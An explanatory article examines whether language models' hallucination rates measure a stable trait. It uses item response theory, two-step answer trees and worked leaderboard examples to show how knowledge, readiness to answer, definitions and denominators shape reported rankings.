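# Is the tendency to hallucinate a stable trait of a language model? What latent trait measurement shows

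## What a hallucination score measures, and what a stable trait would be

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce false statements as fluently and confidently as true ones. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. Several organisations test models for them and publish leaderboards, ranked tables that give each model's hallucination rate, the share of cases that the testers scored as hallucinations. Whether this rate reflects a lasting property of the model, as fuel consumption does for a car, is a question for psychometrics, the branch of psychology that studies how to infer traits from test answers.

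In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported hallucination rates of 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol on AA-Omniscience, its set of difficult factual questions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists rates of 4.2% and 12.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark. Astra did better than Sol on both tests, but its own rate was twelve times as high on AA-Omniscience as on OpenAI's benchmark. A law firm that wants to ask Astra about case law cannot tell from either figure what rate to expect, or whether Astra would still hallucinate less than Sol on those questions.

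Some of the gap may come from differences in the denominator. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered in part or declined. OpenAI's denominator is harder to establish. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the technical document accompanying the model does not even give the number of test items (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026).

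The choice of denominator can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, model A answers 80 correctly and 15 wrongly and declines 5, while model B answers 40 correctly and 24 wrongly and declines 36. As a share of all questions, wrong answers are 15% for A and 24% for B, so A looks safer. As a share of the questions not answered correctly, they are 75% for A and 40% for B, so B looks safer.

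### Hallucination, abstention and doubt

Testers also disagree about what to count. On the strict definition, a hallucination is a wrong or unsupported statement that the model presents as true without signalling doubt. Abstention is declining to answer, or saying that one does not know. Between them lies the hedged guess ("I am not sure, but maybe 1912"), which can be wrong and still warn the reader to check. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, group hedged guesses with abstentions as "expressed uncertainty" and keep both apart from hallucination, on the ground that a confident error is the more dangerous kind because nothing in it prompts the reader to look further. (They then divide hallucinations according to whether some rewording of the question brings out the right answer.)

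Few researchers have used such a strict definition. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. In 35% of them, the term meant a confident or plausible error. In 40%, it meant any factual error, even one stated tentatively. In 21%, it meant output unfaithful to a supplied text, and in 4%, output that contradicts itself. The team also surveyed 24 researchers who had been first authors on hallucination papers, before telling them its hypotheses. Of these, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work had done so. The survey is small, but a few unusual respondents could not explain so wide a gap.

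A model that hedges often will score badly if any factual error counts as a hallucination and well if only confident errors count, while a model that never hedges gets the same score under both definitions. Two careful testers could therefore use the same transcripts and rank the two models in opposite orders on a leaderboard.

### Errors of memory and departures from a document

The word "hallucination" is also ambiguous because its meaning has widened. Kim and colleagues recount that in earlier research on machine-written text, it mostly meant content unfaithful to a source that the system was supposed to summarise or translate. When people began asking models questions without providing a source, the word came to cover false statements about the world as well. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) distinguishes factuality, or correctness about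 the world, from faithfulness, or adherence to the input. Suppose an article states that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A model that summarises the article and says the regulator rejected the vaccine has made a faithfulness error. The same mistake is a factuality error if the model makes it when asked about the vaccine without the article.

The same sentence can meet one standard and fail the other. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of nine tasks from summarising news to citing research papers, counts a claim in a summary as hallucinated when the source text does not support it, even if the claim is true. A model therefore loses points if it adds a correct date from memory to its summary. Wide knowledge could raise a model's score on a test of factuality but lower its score on a test of faithfulness if the model tends to add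 facts that the source lacks.

Both kinds of leaderboard go by the same name. AA-Omniscience tests recall. The company Vectara's leaderboard has models summarise articles from an unpublished collection and scores how well the summaries agree with the articles. The definitions don't guarantee that a model with a low score on one will have a low score on the other.

### Latent traits, items and totals

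A latent trait is a property that people infer from a pattern of behaviour rather than observe directly. Punctuality is an example. Colleagues see only when someone arrives, perhaps on time on Monday and ten minutes late on Thursday. From many arrivals, they infer how punctual the person tends to be and predict when they will turn up next. Each meeting corresponds to an item, the psychometric term for a single question or task in a test. Items differ in difficulty, since people who would never be late for lunch next door can be late for an eight o'clock meeting across town.

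A total score, such as a count of late arrivals, need not measure one thing. Suppose two colleagues were each late five times last month, one because they left home too late and the other because their train was unreliable. If the office moves to within walking distance of both, only the one who took the train will be late less often. The equal totals described last month accurately but couldn't predict this difference, because they had different causes.

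A strong common pattern across many tests does not establish what the tests have in common. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 50 language models to 45 psychological questionnaires. One principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most, accounted for 47.1% of the variance. The questionnaires covered many psychological domains, but the wording of the items suggested that this component partly reflects how readily a model endorses statements about having feelings and bodily experiences. If hallucination tests shared a common dimension, researchers would likewise need to examine what it reflects before calling it a tendency to hallucinate.

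### Three senses of "stable"

The least demanding sense of stability is retest stability, which means that the same model gets about the same result on the same items under the same conditions. Even this is not guaranteed, because models usually choose their words partly at random and testers adjust their set-ups. Forlini tracked OpenAI's announcement through its archived versions. On the afternoon of the launch, the internal hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for Sol, and by the following evening both had returned to their original values. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. Astra's rate was seven or eight points lower than Sol's in either version, but the claim that Sol hallucinates about three times as often would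 have become "nearly five times" under the temporary figures.

Stability across items means that models rank in the same order on different questions. Order matters here because changing the questions can move every score at once. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience, most models' net scores (which reward right answers and penalise wrong ones) went down, although no model had changed. How well the order holds depends on how different the new questions are. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on its public and private questions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This shows that the order carries over to more questions from the same benchmark, but it does not show whether the order carries over to a different task, such as summarising a contract.

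A buyer will often care most about stability across conditions, meaning that models keep the same order when there is a change in the prompt, the language, the setting for how long the model reasons, or the grader (the person or program that decides whether a response is a hallucination). Evidence from personality-style questionnaires is mildly encouraging. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compared models' answers in Chinese and English and found that a model remained recognisable across the two, both from the answers it chose and from the pattern of questions it left unanswered. Profiles still shifted with the language, and how much they shifted depended on the questionnaire's subject. A recognisable pattern of non-answers is what we would expect if readiness to answer were a trait. But the result doesn't show that the order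 of models is stable, because a model can be recognisable in both languages and still rank differently in each.

Retest stability on its own is weak evidence of a trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, and five of the models returned the same number for every item. Such a model would get the same score on a retest, but that score would not measure its personality.

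### Four accounts of why models differ

If two models get different hallucination rates, the simplest explanation is that they differ in one general trait. Training shapes the whole model, so a habit of asserting things on thin evidence should show up equally in medicine and law, and in summaries and answers from memory. If this explanation is right, hallucination tests of every kind should correlate positively, a model's rate on one test should predict its rank on the others, and a buyer would need only one hallucination score to compare models. Astra hallucinates less than Sol on two very different tests, which fits this explanation but fits the others nearly as well. Two unrelated tests would rank two models in the same order half the time, and Astra, the newer model, also beats Sol on most of the other measures in OpenAI's announcement.

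Another account holds that a hallucination rate blends two traits, knowledge and answering tendency, because a model gives a confident wrong answer when it lacks the right one and answers anyway. The proportions of the blend depend on the test. The top of the AA-Omniscience table seems to fit this account. In autumn 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68% of all questions. In an earlier version of the table from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Given how the firm calculates the rate, MiniCPM5-1B must have avoided giving a wrong answer on nearly every question it could not get right, which is valuable but does not show wide knowledge. *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, knew more than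 its peers but gave wrong answers more often and admitted ignorance less often. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's first place on the combined index mainly to a low hallucination rate, and the high places of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy.

These cases are the extremes of a table, and the two-trait account requires knowledge and the tendency to answer to vary separately across all models. If the account is right, permission to say "I don't know" should change how often a model answers but not what it knows. The ranking of models should also change with the difficulty of the questions. When most questions are easy, the share of wrong answers among all questions should depend largely on knowledge, but when no model can know the answer, it should depend only on how readily a model answers.

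Ravichander and colleagues offer the best evidence for the view that models have several unrelated tendencies to hallucinate, one for each kind of task. They collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models on nine tasks and found that no single domain strongly predicted how much a model would hallucinate in the others. They also found that different errors seemed to have different causes. The names of nonexistent software packages that models gave often appeared verbatim in training data, so the models seem to have repeated an existing error. When models gave US senators the wrong university, the correct information was often in the training data and the models had failed to use it. If different faults produce different hallucinations, there is little reason to expect a model with one fault to have the other. If this view is right, tests of the same kind should correlate highly, tests of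 different kinds should have correlations near zero, and a leaderboard would need a column for each task.

In that study, GPT-4's hallucination score ranged from 4% to 86% of the individual facts it generated, depending on the task. This range shows that the tasks differ greatly in difficulty, but it isn't evidence against a general trait, because all 14 models could still rank in the same order on every task. The evidence against a general trait is that their order changed between tasks. That evidence is limited because 14 models are few for estimating a correlation, they date from 2024 or earlier, and the study ranked them by a "utility" score that also gives credit for declining when a model should.

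On the most sceptical account, the differences are largely an artifact of the items, prompts and graders. The strongest support for this comes from outside hallucination research. A good personality inventory contains items that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. In a sample of 20,993 people, Meyer and colleagues found the expected negative correlation between the two kinds of item, −0.82 for neuroticism. Among the 56 language models it was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one kind of item also agreed more with its opposite. Across the five personality traits, the team attributed 81–90% of the variation between models to a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of an item's content, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. They also showed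 that a tester could manufacture a profile for a model by choosing the items.

Hallucination tests have no rating scale, and in the same study the bias was weaker in the most capable models, so the percentages do not transfer, but the mechanism might. A model that always answers earns credit on answerable questions whenever it guesses correctly. But HALOGEN also contains requests to describe the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, whose lives did not overlap, and on these the model hallucinates every time. The tester therefore determines much of the model's rank by choosing how many questions of each kind to include. Other choices can have similar effects: the wording of the prompt, the strictness of the grader, or the inclusion of items that are harder for one developer's models than for equally able models from another, which psychometricians call differential item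 functioning. If the sceptics are right, the order of models should change whenever a tester changes these things, even though the models stay the same.

The four accounts could all be partly true. A modest general trait could affect scores on every test, while knowledge and the tendency to answer vary separately on recall questions, some models have a separate weakness in summarising, and prompts and graders add noise. Even Meyer and colleagues' decomposition, which is discouraging for personality testing, attributes between a tenth and a fifth of the variation between models to the traits themselves. The size of each share still has to be measured, and a leaderboard with one number per model cannot provide it, because any single column of figures is compatible with all four accounts.

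## How latent trait models represent hallucination

A model's hallucination rate depends on both the model and the questions it is asked. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychometricians developed for ability tests, uses separate parameters for each. With these parameters, we can define a stable tendency to hallucinate and calculate what a leaderboard would show if two models each had one.

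### The chance of a correct answer

The simplest IRT model needs one number for the respondent and one for the item. Call the respondent's knowledge θ (theta) and the item's difficulty b. Then

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose knowledge θ equals the item's difficulty b answers correctly half the time. It is right 73% of the time if its knowledge is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below. The probability depends only on the gap between θ and b, so adding ten to every θ and every b would leave all the probabilities unchanged. A knowledge of 1 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the items' difficulties.

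Some items separate strong respondents from weak ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)).

With a discrimination of a = 2, a model one unit above a question's difficulty answers correctly 88% of the time. With a = 0.5, the figure is only 62%, and a correct answer is weaker evidence of the model's knowledge. Ambiguous questions often have low discrimination because knowledge is little help in answering them. For multiple-choice tests, psychometricians often add a guessing parameter, since a respondent who knows nothing will sometimes pick the right option.

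Question difficulties measured in school exams do not transfer well to language models. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared 18 language models with human test takers on reading, US history and economics questions. The models' confidence in the right answer was only weakly related to how easy people had found the question, and on some history items for nine- and ten-year-olds the relation was negative. Researchers therefore have to estimate difficulty from language models' answers, which is hard when there are few models to test.

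These formulas rest on three assumptions. The first is that a single θ governs every item. If knowledge of medicine and knowledge of law vary separately, θ is a blend of the two that changes with the proportion of medical questions. The second is local independence, which means that among respondents with the same θ, success on one item does not help predict success on another. Two questions about the same obscure battle would break this assumption, because a model that has learned the wrong year may well get both wrong. The test then contains less information than its number of items suggests. The third is that more of the trait never lowers the chance of success, which is reasonable for knowledge but much less so for a readiness to answer.

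### Average accuracy as the quantity itself

Most evaluations report the share of questions a model answered correctly, without fitting curves. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that reporting this share also implies a theory of what is being measured, though evaluators seldom state it. The theory is classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error that averages to zero. The true score is the average a model would reach over many parallel versions of the test, so it depends on the test as much as on the model. For this reason, Borsboom (2009), in *Latent variables*, objects that classical test theory does not adequately represent the attribute testers want to measure.

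The two theories can disagree about the same answers. Take four items with difficulty 0, two with a discrimination of 2 and two with a discrimination of 0.5. One model gets only the two sharp items right, and another gets only the two blunt ones right. Both have an accuracy of 50%. In the two-parameter model, the θ that makes the observed answers most probable is about 0.86 for the first model and −0.86 for the second. (In the one-parameter model they would tie, because there the estimate depends only on the number of correct answers.)

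Jo and Wilson tried both approaches on seven open models and tasks from two benchmarks. The rankings mostly agreed, but the interpretation sometimes changed. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on one of them because its questions were easier. They argue that both approaches treat errors as random noise, whereas a language model's errors shift systematically with the phrasing of the question, the sampling settings and the surrounding conversation, so they do not conclude that IRT is the correct theory. A benchmark usually contains only one phrasing of each question, so nobody can tell from the results whether a question was hard or badly worded for that model.

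### Three outcomes in two steps

A model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly or abstain. Scoring each response only as "hallucinated" or "did not hallucinate" groups correct answers with abstentions. If the same curve is used to measure proneness to hallucinate from these scores, it assigns nearly the same trait level to a model that answers almost every question correctly and one that declines almost every question.

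Psychometricians have long faced this problem with people who leave questions blank. *Modeling Nonignorable Missing Data With Item Response Theory (IRT)*, a 2010 report from the testing organisation ETS, notes that most international studies score omitted answers either as missing or as wrong. Scoring them as wrong treats caution as ignorance, while scoring them as missing is harmless only if the omissions carry no information about ability, and people may well skip the questions they cannot answer. *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models* (Holman and Glas, 2005) presents an IRT procedure for checking whether testers can safely ignore the gaps and for correcting the results when they cannot. Later work in this line, such as *Nonignorable data in IRT models* (Glas, Pimentel and Lamers), jointly estimates a model for the answers and a model for the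 propensity to omit them.

De Boeck and Partchev (2012), in *IRTrees*, draw such models as a tree. At the top branch, the respondent either omits the item or responds. At the lower branch, which only those who respond will reach, the answer is wrong or correct. Each branch has its own trait and its own item parameter. Applied to language models, the top branch is

P(attempt) = σ(φ − t),

where φ (phi) is the model's answering tendency and t is the item's threshold, or how strongly the item discourages an attempt. The lower branch is the familiar curve for knowledge:

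P(correct, given an attempt) = σ(θ − b).

Multiplying along the branches gives the three outcomes:

- P(abstained) = 1 − σ(φ − t)
- P(correct) = σ(φ − t) × σ(θ − b)
- P(hallucinated) = σ(φ − t) × (1 − σ(θ − b))

This is the two-trait account in symbols: hallucination has no trait of its own, and it takes both φ and θ to predict it.

To fit the tree, De Boeck and Partchev split each response into two values, one for each branch. An omission becomes a 0 at the top branch and a blank at the lower one, a wrong answer becomes 1 and 0, and a correct answer becomes 1 and 1. An omission therefore affects the estimate of knowledge only indirectly, through the correlation between the traits, which the procedure also estimates. If respondents who omit a lot also tend to know less, each omission lowers the estimate of knowledge a little. The method can also show that the two branches depend on a single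 trait, in which case one number per model would be enough.

Under the strict definition, a hedged wrong guess is not a hallucination, so a fuller version of the tree would need another branch to separate confident answers from hedged ones. Partchev and De Boeck similarly split intelligence test responses into fast and slow, then into correct and incorrect. They needed three traits to fit the data: speed, accuracy when fast, and accuracy when slow. The two accuracy traits were highly correlated. The same design could show whether a language model's confident and hedged answers draw on the same knowledge.

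### Fixed traits, reversed ranking

Suppose two models have traits that never change. Model A knows a lot and answers readily (θ = 1, φ = 1). Model B knows less and is more cautious (θ = −1, φ = −1). Every item has a threshold of t = 0, so A attempts 73% of items and B attempts 27%. On an easy item with b = −2, A gets 4.7% of its attempts wrong, so it gives a wrong answer 3.5% of the time (73% of 4.7%). B gets 27% of its attempts wrong, so it gives a wrong answer 7.2% of the time (27% of 27%). The table repeats the calculation for harder items and adds the rates with AA-Omniscience's denominator.

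| Item difficulty | A, share of all items | B, share of all items | A, share of items not answered correctly | B, share of items not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = −2 (easy) | 3.5% | 7.2% | 11.4% | 9.0% |
| b = 0 | 19.7% | 19.7% | 42.2% | 21.2% |
| b = 2 (hard) | 53.4% | 25.6% | 66.5% | 25.9% |

As a share of all items, A hallucinates half as often as B on easy questions and twice as often on hard ones. Neither model changes between the rows, and no item shows differential item functioning. A does better on easy questions because it knows more than B, and worse on hard ones because it is readier to answer. On a benchmark that mixed the easy and hard items, A would have the lower rate only if fewer than about 12% of the items were hard.

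The middle row shows why a single curve cannot fix the yes-or-no approach. A model halfway between A and B, with θ = 0 and φ = 0, attempts half the items and gets half of those wrong, so it hallucinates on 25% of all items, more than either A or B. The hallucination rate therefore rises and then falls along the line from B to A, and a curve that only rises or only falls cannot fit this pattern.

With the other denominator, B has the lower rate in every row. The reason becomes clear if we divide hallucinations by abstentions:

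P(hallucinated) / P(abstained) = e^(φ − t) × (1 − σ(θ − b) ) × 1.

On very hard items the bracket approaches 1, because no model knows the answer, and the ratio depends only on answering tendency. A leaderboard with this denominator therefore comes closer to ranking models by answering tendency as its questions get harder. Rankings can still reverse between easy and hard items if the gap in knowledge is wider than the gap in answering tendency. For example, if A's knowledge is raised to 2, its rate on items not answered correctly becomes 4.7% on easy items, compared with 9.0% for B, and 57.6% on hard items, compared with 25.9% for B.

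The example fixes t at 0, so both models attempt hard questions as often as easy ones. A model that could partly predict its own errors would attempt fewer of the hard ones. If we represent this by setting the threshold equal to the difficulty, t = b, A hallucinates on 4.5% of the easy items and 19.7% of the hard ones, while B hallucinates on 19.7% of the easy items and 4.5% of the hard ones. The rates on hard items are much lower than with t fixed at 0, but A still hallucinates less than B on easy items and more on hard ones.

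Even in this version, a model can react only to how hard an item is in general. It might also decline to answer because it lacks that particular answer. *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions* distinguishes these possibilities for human tests, where omission may depend on a general propensity to omit, on the response the person would have given to that item, or on both. The tree as written covers only the general propensity. Signal detection theory is designed to measure a further quantity, how well a model distinguishes the answers it has from those it lacks.

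### Tendencies that can be too weak or too strong

In the tree, a higher φ always means more attempts, but more attempts are not always better. A model with a very low φ withholds answers that it knows, and a model with a very high φ bluffs. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose an IRT model for tendencies of this kind, which they call propensities. Each item has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and a respondent is likely to succeed if its propensity lies between them:

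P(success) = A × σ(a(φ − l)) × σ(a(u − φ)).

The first curve falls towards zero when the propensity is too weak for the item, and the second does so when it is too strong. The constant A (unrelated to model A) makes success certain at the middle of the interval. The slope a is steeper for narrow intervals, which keeps the chance of success close to 50% at either limit. If an item has no upper limit, the second curve equals 1 everywhere and the model reduces to the ordinary two-parameter model.

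One of the four propensities studied is ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. In a sample item, a journalist asks an economics analyst how an experimental biomedical technology will affect financial markets. The analyst can offer a confident analysis, admit a lack of expertise and suggest other experts, or talk about inflation instead. GPT-4.1 annotated the item with the interval from −3 to +2, on a scale from −3 (very reserved) to +3 (very forward). With a basic slope of 1, the formula gives a respondent at 0 a 99% chance of choosing the sensible option. The chance falls to 52% at +2 and 19% at +3.

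A single number, such as the midpoint, could not replace the interval. The midpoint is 0 both for items that require an exactly neutral respondent, where the interval is a single point, and for items on which the propensity makes no difference, where the interval covers the whole scale.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave their items to 12 language models, first without instructions and then with prompts to be more reserved or more forward. Without instructions, the models' ultracrepidarianism scores ranged from −0.71 to +0.64. With the prompts, GPT-4o's scores alone ranged from −1.77 to +1.34, more than twice as wide a range. An estimate of ultracrepidarianism therefore describes a model together with its instructions. Because the prompts explicitly called for a bias, these results do not show that ordinary rewording would shift a model's score as much.

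The team then tested whether propensities help predict success on 360 questions, half of which the accompanying text did not answer. For each model, they trained a classifier that used 18 ratings of the abilities each item demands to predict which items the model would get right. Adding the item's ultracrepidarianism interval raised the average AUROC from 0.673 to 0.689 under the neutral prompt. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure; guessing would score 0.5.) The gain is small, and it comes from information about the items, since the classifiers did not use the model's own estimated propensity. The result is therefore better evidence that questions differ in how much restraint they require than that a model's position on the scale carries over to new tasks.

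These items also do not measure hallucination directly. In the economics item, the model reads about a lack of expertise and chooses what the analyst should do about it. A model can choose the modest option there and still invent a citation when it does not know one, because nothing in the second situation indicates that it lacks the knowledge.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the approach to 28 propensities, from risk aversion and the need for power to the "Big Five" personality traits and values such as tradition. The battery has 8,376 machine-written items, 252 of them on ultracrepidarianism. Within each propensity, half of the items detect only an excess and half only a deficiency. To check the items, the team had GPT-5.1 annotate their intervals without seeing the ones the generator intended. The two sets of intervals matched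 exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level at both limits for 83.2%. This checks consistency between two language models using the same rubrics, and the team states that there is no ground truth for the intervals. The battery could be used to measure answering tendency, but it does not yet include an estimate of any model's propensity, so it provides no evidence so far on whether that tendency is stable.

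### A cause of the answers or a summary of them

All of these models treat the trait as one cause of the answers, but a score can also be just a summary of measurements. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) sets out the difference, citing Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox (1991). In a reflective model, the trait causes the responses. For example, being dominant leads people to agree that they would make good military leaders. In a formative model, the measurements make up the score. Socioeconomic status, for instance, combines income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases a person's status rather than resulting from it.

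On a reflective reading, one trait causes hallucinations in medicine, law and summarising, so test scores in these areas should correlate. A tester could also replace the medical questions with new ones of known difficulty and still measure the same trait. If a developer reduced the trait, hallucinations should fall in all three areas, including any that the test left out.

A formative index permits none of these inferences. Its components need not correlate, and changing them changes what the index means. Suppose a developer stops a model from inventing software packages. The model's average over a set of tasks that includes programming will improve, but this gives no reason to expect better answers about medicine. An index can still be useful. An insurer could weight the tasks by how often its clients perform them and by the cost of an error, then check whether the index predicts claims.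 The insurer would have to choose the weights to suit that purpose, because there is no underlying trait to determine them.

In the two-step tree, two traits, knowledge and answering tendency, cause a model's responses. The hallucination rate is an index that combines these traits, and the tester's choice of items determines how much each contributes. A and B could therefore swap ranks on a different set of items, even if neither model had changed.

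In network models, which Fried discusses alongside reflective and formative models in *New paper*, the observed items cause one another rather than sharing a common cause or forming an index. Errors in long answers could arise this way. A language model that invents a court case in its opening sentence may then invent a judge and a ruling to match. A grader who counted the three errors as separate items would find a strong correlation among them even if the model had no general tendency to hallucinate.

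A good statistical fit does not establish which reading is right. Borsboom and colleagues recount that people's coin tosses, scored as answers to test items, fit the one-parameter model perfectly, though no ability produces them. They also point out that a model with five continuous traits predicts the same correlations as one with six distinct types of person. By the same rule, correlations cannot distinguish one continuous trait from two types. What looks like a continuous scale of hallucination could therefore be a mixture of models that were trained to abstain and models that were not.

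Even if a latent trait is real, it may not explain what happens inside an individual. Borsboom and colleagues argue that the standard models explain only differences between people. On this view, intelligence may explain why Einstein outscored someone else without producing Einstein's answers. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger later objected that a latent variable must act within individuals to be a cause at all. Borsboom (2017), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits this argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind interpreting such models causally.

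The dispute is hard to resolve for people because nobody can adjust a person's intelligence and test them again. Borsboom and colleagues contrast this with height, where platform shoes let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller man. Language models are closer to the height case, because a tester can instruct model A to answer less readily until it attempts as few questions as model B, then check which questions it declines and how often its remaining answers are right. If answering tendency works within a model as it does between models, A's attempts should also fall to B's level on new items, while its accuracy on the questions it still attempts should continue to depend on its own knowledge.

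## What hallucination leaderboards report, and who marks the answers

Before a leaderboard ranks models by hallucination rate, testers have to choose the questions, tell the models what to do when unsure, mark the answers and decide what to divide the number of errors by.

### How AA-Omniscience arrives at a rate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how Artificial Analysis built the first version of its test. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative publications, covering 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. The agent then rewrote or discarded questions that were ambiguous or depended on one document. For example, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which could have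 many answers, to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The firm also tried the questions on models from several laboratories to make sure the set was hard. Every question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number.

The models work from memory, without documents or search. They are told to give only the answer and to say if they do not know it, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This leaves little room for a hedged guess, so a model that is 60% sure of a date can either state it flatly or decline. The rate therefore depends partly on how closely a model follows a request to be careful, and a user who makes no such request may see different behaviour.

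A second language model, the grader, compares each response with the reference answer and labels it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted).

The firm also reports accuracy, which is the percentage of all questions answered correctly, and a net score, which is accuracy minus the percentage of all questions answered incorrectly.

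At the launch in November 2025, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. These figures mean that out of every 100 questions, GPT-5 got 39 right and about 49 wrong, while Haiku got 16 right and about 22 wrong. Among answers that were plainly right or wrong, 44% of GPT-5's were right, compared with 42% of Haiku's, so users had no more reason to believe an answer from Haiku than one from GPT-5. Haiku had a lower hallucination rate because it withheld an answer far more often when it did not have the right one.

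Models can also get too much credit for declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have a net score of 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested. They considered the problem rare in practice, because the most cautious model still attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious 65%. The tiny MiniCPM5-1B's later 1% rate suggests that it has become less rare. The firm's overall ranking of models has the same weakness. In the version described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of a model's overall score and the complement of its hallucination rate for 5%, so a model that declined every question would get the full 5%.

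### The figures of late 2026

According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet Astra's hallucination rate was 59% at maximum effort. Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, had a rate of 50% in late October. In the Artificial Analysis table, two Google models at high effort had much lower rates, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Each developer defines its own effort levels, so "high" and "maximum" are not fixed amounts of reasoning.

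For two of these models, the table also gives a net score, from which we can work out accuracy and the share of wrong answers. If c is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers is h(1 − c), and the net score is c − h(1 − c). Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, so its accuracy must be about 65%, with wrong answers on 17% of all questions. Carbon has a net score of 54, so it must answer about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Opus gives somewhat more correct answers but makes almost four times as many errors. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does, and the net score counts a wrong answer as doing exactly as much harm as a right answer does good.

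These figures come from version 1.1 of the test, a set of 3,000 questions that Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 that it had published, corrected others and added new ones. It warns that scores are not directly comparable with those from version 1. GPT-6 Astra's 51% came from version 1, so some or all of the rise to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra could be due to the new questions.

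The change of version should also have affected accuracy and the hallucination rate differently. Removing questions that nearly every model answers correctly lowers accuracy. It barely changes the hallucination rate of a model that answered them correctly, because that rate's denominator excludes correct answers. The questions the firm added could move the rate in either direction.

### Identical behaviour, different rates

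Dividing by the number of questions a model missed limits the measure to what the model does when it lacks the answer. This doesn't fully remove the influence of knowledge, because a model is more likely to guess on some questions than on others, and what it knows affects which ones it misses.

Suppose a test has 500 tempting questions, about things that sound familiar, and 500 obscure ones, about things a model has learned almost nothing about. Three models take the test, and they differ only in what they know. Of the questions whose answers it doesn't know, each model guesses wrongly on 80% of the tempting ones and 30% of the obscure ones, and declines the rest.

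| Model | Tempting questions missed | Obscure questions missed | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 400 | 400 | 320 + 120 = 440 | 440/800 = 55% |
| Q | 100 | 400 | 80 + 120 = 200 | 200/500 = 40% |
| R | 400 | 100 | 320 + 30 = 350 | 350/500 = 70% |

Q looks more cautious than P only because it knows more of the tempting answers, which leaves mostly obscure questions in the denominator of its rate. R knows 300 more obscure facts than P and makes 90 fewer errors, but its rate is 15 points higher. If a developer taught P those 300 facts, its position on the leaderboard would get worse.

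Demographers have the same problem when they compare death rates in a town of pensioners and a town of students. They solve it by applying each town's death rate at each age to one standard population. A tester could likewise apply each model's guessing rate on each type of question to a standard mix. With equal numbers of both types, all three models would have a guessing rate of 55%. The tester would need to know which questions are tempting and how often each model guessed on each type, and a single overall rate doesn't show either.

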